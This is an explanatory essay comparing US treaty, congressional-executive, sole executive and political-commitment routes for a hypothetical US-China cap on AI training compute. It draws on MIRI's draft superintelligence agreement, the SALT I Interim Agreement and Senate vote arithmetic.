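# Executive Agreements, Ratified Treaties and Political Commitments as Fast Routes to International AI Limits

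## The legal forms an AI agreement could take

International AI limits are restrictions on building or using advanced artificial intelligence that two or more governments agree to observe. Governments can put these restrictions into several kinds of document, which differ in who must approve them, whether they are legally binding and how easily a later government can withdraw.

In a hypothetical deal, the United States and China agree that for five years neither will let anyone on its territory train an AI model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations (a billion billion billion), and that each government will tell the other about its largest training runs. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and the number of operations is a common measure of the computing power used. The cap would most affect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, but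 the parties to the deal would be the two states.

### Two meanings of "treaty"

If the two governments wrote the cap down and meant it to be legally binding, international lawyers would call it a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out general rules for making and keeping agreements between states, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a protocol, a memorandum or an exchange of letters can qualify.

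American lawyers usually use the word "treaty" more narrowly. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for members of Congress, reserves it for agreements that the president submits to the Senate under Article II and that at least two thirds of the senators present vote to approve. A binding agreement that the president makes without that vote is an executive agreement. This distinction is domestic, and a draft by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, gives both kinds the same status in international law. The draft appears in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*. China would therefore have the same legal claim against the United States under either kind of agreement.

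"Senate-ratified treaty" is a clearer name for a treaty in the US sense, and it lets "treaty" keep its international meaning. The term is slightly inaccurate, because the Senate consents to a treaty and the president ratifies it. US usage is also not entirely consistent. In 1982 the Supreme Court interpreted "treaty" in one statute to include executive agreements.

The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but US courts and the executive branch treat much of it as customary international law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. Mulligan cites a witness who told a Senate committee in 2016 that the Senate disagrees on important points.

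### From negotiation to entry into force

If the two governments choose a form that needs ratification, their negotiators must first agree on a text. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can act for a country automatically, while other negotiators normally need "full powers", a document that authorises them to do so. On the American side, the president alone conducts the talks, generally without consulting the Senate. Once the negotiators agree on the wording, they fix it as the definitive text, often by initialling or signing it.

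If both governments agree that signature expresses consent to be bound, a cap on AI training runs could bind them the day they sign. Most modern treaties require later ratification, however, and the cap would not bind a state that had only signed. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that state would still have a smaller duty not to defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it made clear that it would not join. One training run slightly above the limit might not breach that duty, but rushing to finish several enormous runs before the cap took effect looks like a clearer breach.

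Each country then seeks approval at home under its own rules. If the agreement needs the Senate's consent as a treaty, the US president sends the text to the Senate, which can consent, refuse or consent with conditions. A reservation would change US obligations, for example by exempting military models, and China would have to accept it. An understanding would record how the Senate interprets a term, for example whether later adjustments to a finished model count towards the total. A declaration would state the Senate's position on a related policy question. The president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting the conditions, and if the Senate wants to change the text itself, China has to agree to the new wording.

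Ratification is the formal international act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. Two countries usually ratify a treaty between them by exchanging signed instruments. The president can still decline to ratify after a favourable vote.

An agreement begins to bind its parties when it enters into force. The text can set a date, such as thirty days after the exchange. If it does not, the agreement enters into force as soon as all the negotiating states have consented. The two governments could also agree to apply all or part of the cap provisionally before then. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith and cannot use domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. If Congress refused to fund the office that tracked training runs, and the American reports stopped, the United States would still be in breach of its obligations to China.

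### The four American forms

The executive branch would largely choose which procedure the cap went through. The State Department weighs eight factors, including the risk to the nation as a whole, past practice, the preference of Congress, the need for speed and whether the agreement would work without new legislation. Courts have given little guidance. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court held that this was a political question it could not decide.

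**Senate-ratified treaty.** The approval procedure is described above. The Constitution does not specify how to end such a treaty. During the twentieth century, presidents came to withdraw from treaties unilaterally as the usual practice. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is lawful. In 1979 it ordered the dismissal of a suit by members of Congress over a defence treaty with Taiwan without deciding the question. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions are binding within the executive branch, concluded that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before the president left a treaty.

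In a **congressional-executive agreement**, both houses of Congress authorise or approve the deal by an ordinary act. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* explains that Congress more often gives its authority before negotiations than votes on a finished text. It could, for instance, pass a statute that lets the president agree to training caps within stated bounds, and the statute could also set terms for withdrawal. When Congress authorised membership of the World Health Organization, it provided for one year's notice of withdrawal. It has also ordered presidents to end particular agreements. Where the statute does not restrict withdrawal, the Office of Legal Counsel holds that the president may withdraw without Congress. Some scholars dispute this for trade agreements, because the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce.

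**Sole executive agreement.** The president makes this kind of agreement under the office's own constitutional powers, without a vote in Congress, and can end it the same way. It is equally binding in international law, but it can cover only promises that the president has the constitutional authority to carry out. The extent of that authority is unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists recent agreements, including one setting up a reconstruction investment fund with Ukraine, for which the State Department cited only the president's power over the "conduct of foreign relations". The department did not elaborate, and the courts have said little about the scope of that power.

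A 1961 law, since amended, might rule this form out for the cap. It generally bars the executive from obliging the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except through a treaty or an act of Congress. Whether a training cap limits "armaments" is arguable, but the argument that it does would be stronger if the cap covered the armed forces' own models.

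The boundary between congressional-executive and sole executive agreements is also blurred. The Obama administration argued that it could join some agreements partly because existing statutes let it carry them out, even though no statute expressly authorised them. Critics answered that the power to implement a deal does not include the power to make one. The administration used a similar argument for the Paris Agreement on climate change, which it joined without a Senate vote. Mayer Brown's *Sole Executive Agreements and Their Role in US Law* (2023) reports that President Trump took the United States out in November 2020, and that President Biden signed an order to rejoin on his first day in office, in January 2021.

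(A further category, the executive agreement made under an earlier treaty, is of little use for a first AI deal. It needs an existing Senate-approved treaty that authorises it.)

**Political commitment.** The two governments could instead announce the cap in a joint statement that neither intends to be legally binding. Breaking it would have political consequences but would not violate international law. The parties' intention distinguishes this form from a binding agreement. Under the State Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), vague language suggests that the parties did not intend to be bound, and the title does not determine whether they are. A numerical cap with a reporting duty is quite precise, so governments that want only a political commitment would be wise to say so in the text.

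Presidents claim the power to make political commitments without Congress, though Congress has contested how far that power extends. A president who makes a commitment this way can also abandon it without Congress. The State Department has relied on this power for a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI. The 2026 understandings between the United States and China, such as the one reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also appear to be political commitments.

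Congress would normally learn of the cap even if it had no vote on it. The State Department must send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees the text of executive agreements each month and, since 2023, the text of important non-binding instruments too. But the rule exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

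| Form | Approval on the US side | Binding in international law? | Who can end it for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-ratified treaty | President and two thirds of the senators present | Yes | The president alone, in modern practice; the law is unsettled |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President and ordinary majorities in both houses, before or after the talks | Yes | The president, unless the statute restricts withdrawal; some scholars dispute this. Congress can also order an end |
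| Sole executive agreement | President alone | Yes | The president alone |
| Political commitment | President alone | No | The president alone |

The right under US law to end a binding agreement is separate from the agreement's terms. If the cap required six months' notice, a president who withdrew immediately would breach it, even with clear domestic authority to withdraw. Whether any of these forms would oblige a private company to obey the cap depends partly on whether the agreement is self-executing, meaning that US courts can apply it without a further statute.

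The United States makes most of its international agreements without a Senate treaty vote. A State Department count for 1939 to 1989, which the ALI Adviser reproduces, lists 702 Senate-ratified treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so executive agreements were about 94% of the total. Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) puts treaties at less than 7% of agreements since the Second World War era. Few of the executive agreements rested on the president's authority alone. In a study of 1946 to 1972, 88.3% of all agreements were based at least partly on a statute and 5.5% solely on executive authority.

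These figures give a minor postal arrangement the same weight as a nuclear arms treaty. Mulligan lists arms control, probably the subject most similar to a cap on AI training, among those that traditionally go to the Senate. The 94% figure is good evidence that executive agreements are routine, but much weaker evidence about which form a training cap would take.

### Speed, durability and credibility

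The first of three tests for comparing the forms is speed, meaning the time from the start of talks until the limits operate. The imagined cap operates from the day a developer in either country would have to cancel or shrink a training run because of it. That may not be the day the agreement enters into force. Governments can observe a limit early, and an agreement in force can postpone its limits for a year while the two sides build a reporting system.

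Limits are durable if they survive changes of government and changes in the countries' interests. A cap that suits both countries in its first year is tested later, when a new president takes office or one side comes to believe that a much larger model would put it ahead. A government can then end the cap's effect by withdrawing, which ends its membership, or by suspending the agreement, which pauses the obligations without ending the agreement itself.

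Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) measured durability by using methods from medicine to estimate the "survival probability" of 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012. Koremenos (2019) explains that an agreement counted as surviving for as long as it stayed in *Treaties in Force*, the official US list. This measure is practical for thousands of agreements but rather coarse for a single AI cap. An agreement can stay on the list after one party has stopped observing it, and a five-year agreement drops off when it expires even if it did everything its parties wanted.

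A commitment is credible if a rival believes beforehand that it will be kept. Officials in Beijing would have to decide whether to hold back a large training run before they knew whether Washington would restrain American companies, and officials in Washington would face the same decision about China. Their beliefs could be wrong in either direction. Both governments might trust the cap and see it collapse after eighteen months, when a new president withdraws. Or China might doubt the United States and never sign, even though the United States would have kept its word for all five years.

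## The case for a Senate-ratified treaty

The first argument for a Senate-ratified treaty is that AI limits might have to last a long time. The imagined cap on training runs expires after five years, which may be too short if governments want limits because nobody knows how to control a far more capable system. Under some proposals, the restrictions are expected to continue for decades. No one can be elected US president more than twice, so several presidents, probably from both parties, would have to keep a limit that long in place.

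Ratifying a treaty takes a two-thirds Senate vote, which almost always requires senators from the other party, so a president who wins one has the support of part of the opposition. Senators also serve for six years, so many of those who voted for the treaty would still be in office under the next president and would have a public vote to defend if that president tried to drop it.

A 67-vote majority in the Senate would show officials in Beijing that much of the other party, and not only the president, has accepted the downsides of holding back American companies. Needing those votes might also help during the talks, because American negotiators could refuse weak inspections on the ground that the Senate would reject them.

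All this depends on politics, because the Senate's vote does not legally bind a president to stay in a treaty. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, and John Yoo, a law professor who served in the Justice Department, are two of the best-known defenders of the Senate's role. Yet in *Why Rush to Cut Nukes?* they accept that a president can withdraw from a treaty without the Senate, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with a treaty limiting missile defences. A ratified AI cap would last only as long as a president would lose too much support by leaving it. Nyarko did find that treaties tend to outlast executive agreements, though that could reflect the kind of deal that presidents send to the Senate.

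Custom in arms control also favours sending agreements to the Senate. President George W. Bush sent it the 2002 Treaty of Moscow, which reduced deployed nuclear weapons. Yoo's *Rational Treaties* explains that President Obama needed the Senate's approval to ratify New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010 to cut their strategic nuclear stockpiles by 30 percent. A senator could fairly ask why a limit on warheads needed a two-thirds vote and a limit on frontier AI did not. The custom has exceptions, however, since Washington and Moscow observed the limits in SALT II, a 1979 nuclear treaty, for years without ratifying it.

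### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a detailed model agreement of fifteen articles. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and that nobody should build it until researchers can make it safe. They think making it safe could take decades.

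The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the cap in the imagined deal. Some models already exceeded that limit in 2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of finished models, so that developers could not keep improving them. To make secret runs difficult, owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility.

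A cap on operations alone would weaken every year as researchers found more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take little more than 10^22 after four years. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods for general-purpose systems, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. It would not restrict narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

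Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, but that may matter little at this stage. Manheim (2026) argues in *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* that countries with clear and largely shared goals end up with strong treaties, and that negotiators do not need to know the exact rules when they start.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* says it might never have more. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates monitoring. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

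This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the argument for a Senate vote. The council could also amend the agreement itself, and the draft does not require the parties' legislatures to approve the amendment. Senators could consent to one limit and the country could later be bound by another, so they might well attach a condition to their consent to prevent that.

The agreement would have no end date. A party could leave with twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, wording borrowed from arms control. During those twelve months it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or send them abroad. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other parties could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

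Under the agreement's terms, a president who withdrew would have to give up most of the country's advanced AI industry. This requirement would probably deter withdrawal more than a past Senate vote would, if a departing government actually complied. But an executive agreement could contain the same requirement.

### "Treaty" or "agreement"

MIRI called its earlier version a treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared online with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It included a central international agency and a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Its withdrawal terms were essentially the same as the later version's. An August 2025 talk on the project, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, also called for a "global treaty".

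People in and around MIRI disagreed about whether to use the word "treaty". Some warned that national security experts would take it as a sign that the speaker did not know its narrower American meaning. MIRI asked politically experienced people, who advised that "agreement" would win support more easily but would also sound easier to back out of. MIRI kept "treaty" for the book because its leaders wanted to describe what they thought would be enough, even if politicians were not ready to accept it. Others on the staff preferred "international agreement", partly because they expected a lesser agreement to come first. One critic objected that this wording could suggest the president alone could impose a ban on AI companies.

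The choice of word is limited evidence that MIRI wants Senate ratification. Both drafts would be treaties under the Vienna Convention, and none of the fifteen articles in the November text deals with ratification or entry into force. MIRI clearly wants a serious and lasting commitment, but it has not shown that a two-thirds Senate vote would secure one better than an act of Congress would.

### Sanders and the Senate

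The most prominent American politician to ask for a treaty is Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont. In May 2026, before talks between President Trump and President Xi, Sanders, in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, called for progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence. By September Sanders wanted more. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) covered the new demand on 14 September, and Sanders (2026) set it out in a post six days later. Trump "must negotiate a comprehensive treaty" with Xi that would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. (A bill that Sanders announced the same month would direct the United States to pursue international agreements to that end.)

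Sanders compared the task to the nuclear arms agreement that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated in the 1980s, presumably the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That treaty is quite a good precedent for the durability argument, because it had no end date and lasted about three decades under presidents of both parties. It is also a warning that ratified treaties can end, since the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

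Other senators have asked for less. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that seventeen Democrats urged Trump in September to seek common rules with China for testing advanced systems, and to consider a mutual pause. Even if all seventeen and Sanders voted for a treaty, it would be 49 votes short of the 67 needed for the Senate's approval.

### Whether the Constitution requires the Senate's consent

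Some lawyers argue that a president must submit a commitment this large to the Senate as a treaty, because Article II contains the Constitution's only procedure for making treaties. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, used this argument in the 1990s against having both houses approve major trade agreements by simple majorities. His *Taking Text and Structure Seriously* (1995) responded to Bruce Ackerman and David Golove's defence of that practice. Golove's reply in the *New York University Law Review* summarised Tribe as claiming that the text has only one plausible reading, which makes the Senate procedure exclusive and congressional-executive agreements unconstitutional. If simple majorities could produce the same result, the Senate's two-thirds rule would restrain only those presidents who chose to follow it.

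Not every international agreement can need 67 Senate votes, so the case for a treaty needs a test for which ones do. The Heritage Foundation's *Treaty Clause* says the original understanding allowed for less important agreements that are not treaties, because the Constitution mentions "treaties" and "agreements" separately when it restricts the states. Bolton and Yoo (2014) offer the most useful test for AI. They concede that no test may be perfect, but they would judge an agreement by how seriously it affects the country's sovereignty and security. By that test, the case for Senate ratification is strongest when an agreement affects self-defence or national independence.

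An AI cap with China would come very close to both. It would restrict a technology with obvious military uses, and under MIRI's draft a Chinese inspector could stop a training run in an American data centre. If the Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote for any agreements, it seems to require one for this cap.

But supporters of the argument have never agreed on which agreements must be treaties. Reason's *John Yoo Worries About Presidential Presumption* points out that Bolton and Yoo accepted simple majorities for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), but not for climate agreements or the International Criminal Court. Tribe thought NAFTA itself was invalid, as the law professor Michael Dorf recalls in Dorf on Law's *Uh oh, I appear to agree with John Bolton and John Yoo* (2009). The Justice Department's *Whether Uruguay Round Agreements Required Ratification as a Treaty*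 quotes a memorandum on a world trade deal in which Tribe admitted that the Constitution gives little guidance on which agreements count as treaties. He did not try to construct a general test.

Courts are unlikely to settle whether an AI agreement must be a treaty. An appeals court declined to decide that question for NAFTA, and the Supreme Court refused to review the case, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). A challenge to an AI cap that had passed both houses would probably fail in the same way. The constitutional argument matters more in the Senate, where members may oppose a deal because they believe the president has bypassed them.

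### The 34-senator veto

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The two-thirds rule, which is supposed to make a deal durable, may therefore prevent one. This complaint is old, and Yoo's *Laws as Treaties* describes presidents who feared that a Senate minority could frustrate their foreign policy and push the country towards isolationism.

Some defenders of the procedure value it partly for that reason. In a 2009 article, Bolton and Yoo called it a "bulwark" against unwise foreign commitments (quoted in Harper's, *The Lawless World of John Yoo*, 2009). They also argued that it would let Republicans join Obama in a bipartisan foreign policy (quoted by Patashnik in the New Republic). The next year they urged the Senate to reject or amend New START (reprinted in Daily Kos, 2010). The Senate consented to New START that December, so the rule does not stop every arms treaty.

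An AI treaty would start from a weaker position. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that Sanders complained of "no serious discussion" of the extinction threat in the Senate. Some Republicans are concerned about AI. Responsible Statecraft notes that Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have introduced legislation to restrict it in fields such as medicine and banking. But a senator can support that and still refuse to limit American companies by agreement with China. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and saw more room for narrower cooperation.

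Supporters of a treaty can reply that a cap rejected by 34 senators would probably have collapsed anyway, because the next president may well come from their party and withdraw. This is partly right, but it assumes that a short-lived limit does little good. Scher and colleagues, who want a much longer halt, say that even a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. The 34 senators can also block a cap that most voters and the next president would have been happy to keep.

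MIRI answers that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or near miss. The Senate might then have 67 votes for a treaty, which could fix the limits before attention moved on. That is plausible and makes the Senate route worth preparing for, but it offers little to governments that want to act before such a crisis. Scher and colleagues themselves put the formal agreement fourth of six stages. The first stage is a joint declaration by the two heads of state, followed by advance notice of major training runs, and neither would need a Senate vote.

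## The case for executive agreements

A president who had 60 votes in the Senate for a cap on AI training, but not 67, could still make it binding by taking it to both houses of Congress as a congressional-executive agreement. With fewer votes, the president could sign a sole executive agreement, which needs no vote in Congress. The case for using a congressional-executive agreement for such a cap is much stronger than the case for using a sole executive agreement.

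### Approval by both houses

In the 1990s the law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, whom Tribe was answering, defended the decision to put NAFTA through both houses of Congress. They argued that the Constitution offers "alternative systems" for committing the country, one through Congress's power to legislate and one through the Senate's consent to treaties, with "no significant difference" in legal effect. All comprehensive US free trade agreements have gone through both houses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025).

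*Treaties' End* (Hathaway, 2008) went further, arguing that nearly every agreement now sent to the Senate as a treaty should go to both houses of Congress instead. Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, calculated that senators from states with about 8 percent of the population could block a treaty. The Senate rarely votes a treaty down, but it can leave one waiting without a vote. In early 2008 it had 48 treaties pending, the oldest since 1949. Presidents may also choose not to negotiate treaties they expect the Senate to block, and there is no way to count those.

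Hathaway's argument about implementation matters more for AI. If a treaty is not self-executing, the president needs two thirds of the Senate to approve it and then a majority in each house to pass a statute carrying it out. With a congressional-executive agreement, one act can both approve the agreement and implement it, which she calls "one-stop shopping". The same bill could approve the training cap, pay for the office that tracks large runs and set penalties for developers. If the cap needs a statute anyway, making it a treaty adds a Senate vote without removing any other step.

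Hathaway also thinks a congressional-executive agreement can be harder to leave, because Congress can restrict withdrawal in the act that approves it. A president might refuse to obey that restriction, as the Justice Department's 2020 opinion on treaty withdrawal suggests, but could not repeal the act. If Congress wrote the limit on American developers so that it did not depend on the agreement, the limit would remain law after a withdrawal. That would give China some reassurance, although a hostile president might enforce the limit weakly.

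Hathaway's argument covers only agreements that Congress approves after seeing the text. She does not accept advance authorisation as an adequate substitute for a treaty. Congress authorises most congressional-executive agreements in advance, so Nyarko's finding that treaties last longer than executive agreements is weak evidence against her argument.

An AI cap seems to fit the constitutional argument fairly well. Congress could probably limit American companies' training runs under its commerce power without any foreign agreement, and the deal would add a promise to China. The argument is more doubtful for security agreements. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of foreign relations law, considered such executive agreements and treaties generally interchangeable, but Hathaway quotes his warning that "doubts might spark" if a president used an executive agreement for a major alliance or disarmament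 deal.

### The SALT I Interim Agreement

Congress has approved one major nuclear arms limit in this way. On 26 May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two accords in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and the Interim Agreement restricted offensive missiles for five years.

The *Interim Agreement* (Federation of American Scientists, 1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. It allowed the United States up to 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Each country would verify the other's compliance with its own technical means, such as satellites. Either could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised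 its supreme interests.

Department of State (1972) recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses, because the latter was "limited in scope and time" and would apply only while the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) similarly describes the agreement as a "holding action".

The House approved it by 330 votes to 7 on 18 August, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*. In the Senate, Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, objected that the Soviet Union could keep more missiles than the United States. The administration answered that American technology compensated for the gap. "You cannot freeze technology," Jackson replied, in a press report reprinted in Congressional Record (1972). His amendment asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United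 States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union.

The Senate adopted the Jackson amendment by 56 to 35 on 14 September, according to Voteview, and the House accepted the amended resolution by 308 to 4 on 25 September. Nixon signed the resolution, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-448* (1972), on 30 September. The agreement entered into force on 3 October, 130 days after the signing in Moscow.

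The two governments began observing the limits before that date. During the talks they had agreed to do so from signature, unless one of them announced that it would not go ahead with approval. They also continued after the agreement expired on 3 October 1977, when its intended replacement was still unfinished. That September, each government had separately stated that it would keep acting consistently with the limits during talks on the replacement. These statements of intention did not legally extend the agreement.

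This is a good precedent for speed and for the five-year term of the imagined AI cap. The Jackson amendment also shows how Congress can influence the next agreement without reopening the current one. For example, members might accept a temporary AI cap on the understanding that a permanent one would not let China train larger models than the United States.

The SALT I Interim Agreement is a poor precedent for using a vote of both houses to approve a deal that lacks 67 votes in the Senate. The House approved it almost unanimously, and it could enter into force only together with the ABM Treaty, which needed two thirds of the Senate. The agreement was popular, and nothing in the votes suggests that Nixon went to both houses to avoid a likely defeat.

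Later presidents seldom followed Nixon's example. A 1988 State Department memorandum said that the significant arms control agreements of recent decades had all gone to the Senate as treaties "with one exception", presumably the Interim Agreement. The Department of Justice's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) quotes the memorandum but concludes that Congress can authorise an executive agreement on arms control, even one that substantially changes an existing treaty. Besides the Interim Agreement, it lists two deals from 1975 and 1981 on American participation in monitoring and peacekeeping in the Sinai, neither of which limited American weapons. The opinion also comes from the executive branch, which benefits from having a choice of routes.

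### Whether the arms control statute covers AI

The 1961 law on arms limits, now 22 U.S.C. 2573(b), would not block a congressional-executive agreement that both houses approved. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* allows "further affirmative legislation" in place of a treaty, and an act approving the cap would qualify. The statute matters if a president wants to act alone or rely on an older law that does not mention AI agreements.

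A cap that applied only to companies' civilian models would probably fall outside the statute, which refers to the armaments "of the United States". A commercial chatbot is not an armament in the ordinary sense. Another section of the same chapter, on information for arms control officials, lists "armaments" separately from "technology with potential military application", which suggests that Congress did not think "armaments" already included such technology. An opponent could reply that the armed forces buy models from these companies, so a civilian cap limits what they can use. That is true, but by the same reasoning a limit on commercial satellites or computer chips would be a limit on armaments.

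The imagined cap covers everyone on each country's territory, including the armed forces. It would forbid the Pentagon from training a model above 10^27 operations to plan cyberattacks or select targets. That looks like a militarily significant limit, although a court would still have to decide whether a model is an "armament". Negotiators could exempt military models to keep the cap outside the statute, but that would make the cap easier to evade, because either government could describe a large training run as military and carry on.

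A president's lawyers might find another way around the statute. Until 1994 it covered action under "this chapter or any other law". Congress then replaced "law" with "Act" and narrowed the rule to limits that apply "in a militarily significant manner". A president could argue that a sole executive agreement rests on the Constitution and so is not action under an Act. The literal text allows this reading, but it would exempt the agreements that most clearly bypass Congress. The Department of Justice also summarised the rule in 1996 as if it applied to any action that obliged the United States to limit its arms.

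### Agreements on the president's authority alone

Article II of the Constitution makes the president commander in chief and says the president shall receive foreign ambassadors and see that the laws are faithfully executed. It does not mention executive agreements. The Supreme Court has nevertheless upheld some that presidents made alone, mostly to settle claims for money. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), it upheld a settlement that accompanied American recognition of the Soviet government, and said that an international compact does not always require the Senate's participation. In 2003 it similarly supported agreements about insurance claims from the Nazi era.

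These cases are a narrow basis for an AI cap. The claims agreements drew partly on the president's power to recognise foreign governments, which has little to do with limits on training runs. Trade is a closer comparison, since a cap would restrict what companies may make, and presidents acting alone have weaker authority over trade. In 1953 a federal appeals court struck down an executive agreement on potato imports from Canada. The Congressional Research Service doubts that a president can make trade agreements using only the president's own constitutional powers, because the Constitution gives foreign commerce and tariffs to Congress.

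The executive branch claims more authority to make these agreements than the courts have confirmed. The State Department now publishes its legal basis for most executive agreements, and the Congressional Research Service examined a selection of these statements for October 2023 to July 2026. The department relied most often on statutes, though some did not expressly authorise an agreement. Where it relied on Article II alone, it sometimes cited the president's power as "commander-in-chief" as well as the power to conduct foreign relations. It did so for a security agreement with Ukraine and for agreements on the status of American forces in Ecuador and Paraguay.

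None of these examples caps an American weapon or forbids a company to build a product. As commander in chief, the president has the strongest claim to limit the armed forces' AI training runs, but those are the runs the 1961 statute is most likely to protect. The statute probably does not cover private training runs, but the president has little independent power to stop them.

In a sole executive agreement, the president could still promise to tell China about the government's own large training runs, open some federal data centres to visits, set up a joint technical commission and ask Congress to pass a cap. These promises could bind the United States on the day of signature. Such an agreement would be the quickest way to make promises about information legally binding, but it would not limit what the leading American companies train.

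### When Congress would find out

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to report executive agreements to Congress. The department originally had 60 days to do so after an agreement entered into force. Since amendments that took effect in 2023, its monthly reports must include agreements signed but not yet in force. The department must put oral agreements into writing and cite the legal authority for each agreement by article or section. If it relies on Article II, it must explain why. It must also publish most agreements on a public website within 120 days of their entry into force, with exceptions for classified and some military matters.

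Early notice of an AI deal would help Congress only if some time passed between signature and entry into force. An agreement that took effect on signature would already bind the country when the report arrived. Some reports also arrive late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that nearly a third of the 311 agreements and non-binding documents reported between October 2023 and March 2025 were submitted late (described in Cato Institute, 2026). Congress learned of one almost five months after it was final, which is longer than Congress took to approve the Interim Agreement.

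The act gives Congress information but no power to veto an agreement. The president can make a sole executive agreement without a vote in Congress. Members who opposed it could try to withhold money or pass a law against it, but the president could veto the bill, and they would then need two thirds of both houses to override the veto.

### The count in the 2027 Senate

| Route | House | Senate, if all 100 members vote |
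|---|---|---|
| Senate-ratified treaty | No vote | 67 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Simple majority | 60 to end a filibuster, then 51 |
| Congressional-executive agreement under an existing fast-track law | Simple majority | 51 |
| Sole executive agreement | No vote | None |

A filibuster is a delaying tactic that lets a minority prevent a final vote on a bill, and it takes 60 senators to end one. So the realistic difference between a treaty and a congressional-executive agreement is seven votes. (Absences can narrow it. A treaty needs two thirds of the senators present, which would be 60 if only 90 took part, but the number needed to end a filibuster does not fall.)

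Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. If they and the independents who caucus with them had 53 Senate seats and all voted for the cap, a treaty would need 14 Republican votes and a congressional-executive agreement would need 7. Each additional seat would reduce both numbers by one.

The seven extra Senate votes a treaty needs would be among the hardest to win. Hathaway ranked the senators of 2005 to 2006 from liberal to conservative on a standard scale of voting records. The 51st scored 0.217, the 60th 0.343 and the 67th 0.433. The filibuster, which raises the threshold from 51 votes to 60, accounted for more than half of the distance between a bare majority and a treaty majority. Going to both houses makes approval easier, but much less so than if a simple majority were enough in the Senate.

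Congress could prevent a filibuster of the final agreement by passing a fast-track law before the talks, as it long did for trade. Such a law sets the president's negotiating aims and guarantees a vote on the result. The last trade version expired in 2021, and a new one for AI would have to overcome a filibuster. But some senators might find it easier to vote for negotiations than for a finished cap, and American negotiators could then promise China a vote by simple majority.

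Public support in the Senate is far below any of these numbers. Sanders and the seventeen Democrats who wrote to Trump in September would be 42 votes short of even 60.

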